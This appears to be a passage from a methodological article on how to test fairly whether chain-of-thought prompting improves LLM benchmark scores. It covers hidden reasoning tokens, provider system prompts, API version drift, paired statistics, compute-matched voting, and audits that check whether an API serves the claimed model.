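But the same 3 points are a poor guide to whether reasoning helps. A company that reads "chain-of-thought adds only 3 points" might turn reasoning off to save money, and its accuracy would fall from 72% to 45%.

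| Question | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| Should I ask this product to think step by step? | The served system with and without the request |
| Does reasoning help this model on these questions? | The same model with reasoning and with none |
| Which model is more capable under equal conditions? | Both models in the same setup, with the same access to reasoning |
| Which product works best for me? | Each served system with its provider's recommended settings, at a known cost |
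| Did a training method improve the model? | The model before and after training, with suitable settings for both |

ARC Prize now reports two separately labeled scores. Its Standard harness compares models through the same neutral interface, and its Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with features its own provider designed. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that any API customer can use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

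Testing every model through the same interface can still favor one model over another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. Letting each provider choose its own settings removes that handicap, but then the score partly measures how good the provider's software is.

The served system also differs between app and API, and from host to host. A researcher who tests through the API to measure what users get may be measuring a system that most users never see. Even a test of the app measures only the version running that week, and it doesn't show why the score was high or low.

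## How to run a comparison that can be trusted

To measure what reasoning adds, a tester needs evidence that the model reasoned in one condition and not in the other. Sending two different prompts doesn't provide that evidence. Each step in the table deals with one way the comparison can go wrong.

| Step | What it removes or exposes |
|---|---|
| Run the direct, default and step-by-step prompts on the same questions | A default that already includes reasoning |
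| Check that direct responses start with the answer | Visible reasoning in the baseline |
| Record reasoning tokens as well as visible ones | Reasoning in a separate channel |
| Fix the model version, interface and settings, and mix the conditions together | Changes by the provider during the study |
| Repeat each question and compare the conditions question by question | Differences due to chance |
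| Give direct answers as much computation as step-by-step ones | Gains that any extra computation would bring |
| Add control questions that need no reasoning | Gains from formatting and scoring |

### Three prompts and what their scores mean

All three prompts need the same line about the answer format, so that they differ only in what they say about reasoning. The three scores can then separate cases that look alike when a tester runs only two conditions. These numbers are invented:

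| Direct (%) | Default (%) | Step-by-step (%) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 46 | 75 | The model reasons only when asked |
| 45 | 72 | 75 | It reasons by default, but the direct prompt stops it |
| 72 | 72 | 75 | Reasoning adds little, or the direct prompt doesn't stop it |

The last row is ambiguous, and scores alone can't resolve it.

The default prompt in a ready-made test can already ask for step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and printed their prompts. The EleutherAI and OpenAI prompts both tell the model to think step by step, so anyone who adds that instruction to one of them and compares the result with the default is comparing two step-by-step prompts.

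For the direct condition, a tester can copy Sprague and colleagues' check on where the answer begins, set a limit in advance, such as 60 characters, and report how many responses begin their answer after it. If too many do, it is safer to change the prompt and rerun the whole condition than to drop those responses and score the rest. If the model mostly reasons on hard questions, dropping those responses leaves the easy questions and makes direct answers look better than they are.

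### Counting reasoning that the tester can't see

A model can produce a long chain of thought in a separate channel before giving a response that starts with the answer. OpenAI's API returns the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a similar field. Counting the words of the visible reasoning is no substitute for these counts, because for Claude 4 models the API returns only a summary of the thinking, although Anthropic charges for the full version.

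These counts can be missing or wrong. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer reports a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash with 15 tokens in the prompt, 18 in the answer and 175 in total. The other 142 were unlabeled but were very probably reasoning. Another forum post, *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, shows a response that included reasoning text but had a reasoning count of zero. Its other counts added up, so checking the total would not have exposed the error. Response times are another check, since a one-letter answer shouldn't take many seconds without reasoning.

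Token counts also show whether a reasoning setting reached the model. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, one host, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the correct effort level, and the model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings. A tester who looked only at the scores could have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

### Holding the system still

Providers offer dated model versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which are supposed to stay the same. A dated version is better than a general name, which the provider can point at a new model, but it doesn't keep everything around the model constant.

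For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent OpenAI's API the same request 69,600 times over two months, under six model names. Each response carried a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind the response. The four dated versions returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints each, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of any version's responses.

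This is good evidence that the configuration kept changing, but weaker evidence that the answers changed, because OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers and a new one might reflect only different hardware. OpenAI has also deprecated the field, so testers can't rely on it for newer models.

The practical remedy is to send all three prompts for each question within a few minutes, in random order and in separate conversations. A provider change that raises scores by 5 points will then affect all three conditions about equally. Mixing the conditions this way can't correct for a change that affects only one of them, such as a new hidden instruction to reason. But if the tester records the date of every response, a jump in the default score partway through will at least be visible.

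### Repeats and paired statistics

Asking each question once is not enough, even with randomness turned down. Official evaluators in nine countries and the EU warn that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

Since every condition uses the same questions, the tester can compare the results question by question. Suppose 200 questions turn out like this:

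| | Right with step-by-step prompt | Wrong with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with direct prompt | 112 | 8 |
| Wrong with direct prompt | 20 | 60 |

The direct prompt scores 60% and the step-by-step prompt 66%, a gain of 6 points. If we treat the scores as coming from different sets of questions, the 95% margin of error is about 9.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance. However, both prompts were tested on the same 200 questions, so we can compare them question by question. On 172 questions, both prompts were right or both were wrong, so those questions don't help show which prompt is better. Of the other 28, the step-by-step prompt alone got 20 right and the direct prompt alone got 8. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3.6% of the time. The paired margin of error is 5.1 points, so the same data favour a real gain, though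 it may be small.

A tester who collects several answers per question should average them for each question, then compare the averages. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, mistakenly counting 25 answers to each question as 25 independent questions could make the margin of error look as much as five times smaller than it is. A report from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty along with the language model's accuracy, and tests them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A simple comparison of prompts probably doesn't need these statistical models.

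### Giving direct answers the same computation

Sprague and colleagues suggested giving chain-of-thought and direct prompting the same amount of computation, for example by taking a vote over several direct answers. The number of votes depends on what the tester wants to match. If a chain-of-thought response takes 300 tokens and a direct answer takes 5, then 60 direct answers produce the same amount of output. But the model also has to process the question again for each direct answer. If the question is 100 tokens long and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, one chain-of-thought response costs about as much as 13 direct answers.

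Voting only helps where the model already leans towards the right answer. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of yes-or-no question:

| Chance that one direct answer is right | Chance that a majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 25% |
| Average: 63% | Average: 67% |

Voting uses eleven times the computation here and gains less than 4 points. If a single chain-of-thought response gained 20 points on the same questions, the improvement would be hard to explain by extra computation alone, whereas a 3-point gain would give the tester no reason to prefer chain-of-thought to voting.

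The vote requires some randomness, because a model that always picks the most probable token will mostly repeat itself. The tester also has to score only the answer with the most votes. Some benchmarks instead use pass@k, which gives credit if any of k attempts is right. With 11 attempts at a yes-or-no question, random guessing would pass more than 99.9% of the time.

### Control questions

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, used two sets of questions that should need no intermediate steps: single-step arithmetic such as 8 × 6, and well-known facts such as the number of US states. If the step-by-step prompt raises accuracy on questions like these, the cause is probably the answer format or the scoring program. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25%, Epoch AI recorded only 15% for Yi-34B-Chat because answers in the wrong format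 score nothing.

It may be just as useful to include the opposite kind of control, questions that a model very probably can't answer without reasoning. One example is the puzzle of the five boxes with 100 random swaps, where guessing would be right one time in five. If a model with reasoning supposedly off gets nearly all such questions right, it is probably reasoning somewhere, whatever the token count is.

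### What open weights allow

Testers who run an open-weight model on their own computer can read the default template and delete its instructions, keeping the markers that the model expects. They can then run the same questions with and without the deleted text. The difference between the two sets of results is the effect of the hidden prompt, and any reasoning that remains after the deletion comes from the model itself.

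Researchers can also write the beginning of the model's reply. Singh and colleagues needed to do this for Qwen3-4B Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba whose template always opens a reasoning block. On 500 GSM8K questions, the model wrote an average of 575 tokens even when told to give only the answer. The true average may be higher, since they cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. Qwen3-4B Instruct, which has the same architecture but different final training, averaged 24 tokens.

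To get a real baseline, Singh and colleagues started the reply with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and the marker that ends the reasoning block. The Thinking model's answers then had a median length of 6 tokens.

Closing the block worked only with the direct prompt. When the researchers closed it in the same way under a neutral prompt on StrategyQA, the model wrote a median of 1,012 tokens in its visible reply. A tester who closed the block and assumed reasoning was off would have had a baseline badly contaminated by reasoning.

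### A score for hidden reasoning

Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that gets only the question behaves more as if someone had asked it to reason or more as if someone had told it not to. They describe each response with six measurements:

- the time per output token
- the model's average uncertainty about the next token
- how that uncertainty changes over the response
- whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded
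- how much accuracy falls when an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog comes first
- how much accuracy falls when the researchers blank out the model's internal state at steps that seem important, compared with other steps

They put the measurements on a common scale and calculate the distance between two conditions, a and b, as

D(a, b) = √[(6/k) × Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ)²]

The sum runs over the k measurements available for both conditions, and the factor 6/k makes up for missing ones. The score for a question is

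score = D(neutral, direct) − D(neutral, step-by-step)

If the neutral response is 3 units from the direct one and 1 unit from the step-by-step one, the score is +2. A positive score means the neutral response is closer to the step-by-step one.

The raw score was seriously flawed because most of the measurements vary with response length. A model that merely writes longer responses under a neutral prompt looks as if it is reasoning. The researchers therefore removed the part of each measurement that length predicts. The table gives average scores on 50 questions of each type.

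| Questions | Thinking, raw | Thinking, adjusted | Instruct, raw | Instruct, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.37 | +1.87 | +1.77 | +1.41 |
| One-step arithmetic | +1.17 | +0.39 | +0.14 | +0.58 |
| Factual lookup | +1.90 | +0.13 | +0.57 | +0.27 |

Without the adjustment, the Thinking model appears to reason about the number of US states nearly as much as about word problems. In an earlier version, where the researchers closed the reasoning block only in the direct condition, one-step arithmetic scored +2.15 and GSM8K only +1.02. After the adjustment, both GSM8K scores are clearly above zero, and a second software setup gave similar scores of +1.80 and +1.45. Of eight control results across the two setups, five were significantly positive before the adjustment and one after it. That one was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

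Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the score still doesn't prove that hidden reasoning took place. It measures how closely two responses resemble each other, and they can be similar for other reasons. The adjustment may also remove real evidence, because reasoning itself can make a response longer. On StrategyQA, the Instruct model's adjusted score was not significantly above zero.

A reader could also have seen much of the "hidden" reasoning that the score picked up, because the models usually wrote long replies under the neutral prompt. The plain accuracy figures are consistent with this. On GSM8K, the Instruct model got 20% with the direct prompt, 38% with the neutral one and 40% with the step-by-step one. By the mixture formula for contaminated baselines, those figures fit a model that reasons in about 90% of its answers under the neutral prompt. The 40% is oddly low for a modern model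 on school arithmetic, and may mean that the program cut off or misread many answers.

Outsiders can't calculate the full score for a closed model because the last measurement requires changing the model's internal state. That measurement contributed little here, since it was available for only about 41% of responses in the main setup and was zero for most of those. The two uncertainty measurements matter more, and they need the model's probabilities for each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter return any of these probabilities.

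### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A tester can compare an API's responses with a reference sample without knowing what is behind it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester collects about ten responses to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources, and counts the positions at which two responses have the same character. The test statistic is

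distance = average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

If both samples come from the same model, responses from different samples match each other about as well as responses from the same sample, and the distance between the samples is close to zero. In simulations, the test typically caught altered models 77.4% of the time. The alterations included compressing the weights to save money and adding a watermark to the text.

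Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released. All the endpoints from Perplexity failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, which the paper discloses.)

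For a closed model, the reference can be an earlier sample from the same API. Someone running a CoT comparison could collect one sample at the start and another at the end, then compare them. A significant difference would mean something changed during the study. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the test can miss small changes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on resellers of well-known models, warns that passing it doesn't certify that an API is faithful.

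Later methods address some of the gaps. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed queries that a provider can't easily recognise as a test and route to the genuine model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts whose answers are especially sensitive to changes in the model, which cuts the cost to about a thirtieth of that of the next cheapest method of its kind.

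None of these methods shows what changed. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish a substituted model from ordinary differences in how honest hosts run the real one. On 26 ordinary endpoints, its method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. But one host openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. This suggests the method could help detect hidden prompts, but it would flag a different model in the same way, and it requires the genuine model's weights.

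### What to report

Two careful teams can get different scores from the same model. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that different settings caused the gap but can't say which ones, because organisations often report scores without the prompt and temperature. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with an empty system prompt, uses a step-by-step prompt for GPQA Diamond, and publishes the full responses with token counts.

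Official guidance now recommends much the same. NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in January 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on it in its July guidance. The Network asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, prompt templates, reasoning effort, sampling settings and scoring method, and to keep complete logs. It also asks them to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. A tester who tries ten step-by-step prompts and reports the best result on the same questions will overstate the gain.

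Most of this advice is about measuring how capable a model is. A CoT comparison should also report the exact wording of the baseline, the number of reasoning tokens in each condition, the share of direct responses that contained reasoning, and the number of refusals and unreadable answers under each prompt. If the model's reasoning can't be turned off, the report should say so and describe the result as the value of extra reasoning.

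### What an outsider can't determine

Even a careful tester can't see everything a closed model receives. The model might repeat its hidden instructions when asked, but it could also invent them. A reported input token count larger than the tester's own text would suggest that the provider added something, but a provider may leave its additions out of the count. The tester also has to trust that the "none" setting turns reasoning off, and that the provider handles test questions the same way as other users' questions.

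An outside tester will find it even harder to establish why a model reasons without being asked to. The cause could be training or a hidden instruction, and asking more questions through the same API won't show which unless the tester can remove the instruction.

Providers could resolve most of this uncertainty without releasing model weights. They could publish the text they add to API requests, with the date of every change, and say whether the lowest reasoning setting stops all reasoning. They could also let developers send requests with nothing added.

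Someone would still have to check that the published text is the text in use. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss running the model inside secure hardware that signs each response together with a code for the configuration. Any change to the weights or the system prompt would change the code. This would be expensive, and it wouldn't protect against a provider that controlled the whole signing process. The code would show only that the configuration had stayed the same, so the provider would still have to disclose what was in it. Mathematical proofs of correct computation are another option, but an early method that Gao and colleagues cite took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

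The provider could test the effect of its hidden prompt more cheaply by running a few hundred new questions through the same model twice, once with its added text and once without, and publishing both sets of responses. Suppose the model scores 72% with the text on questions that don't ask for reasoning, and 45% when it doesn't reason. If it still scores 72% without the text, its training explains the reasoning. If its score falls to 45% and it stops writing out steps, the hidden prompt was causing the reasoning.
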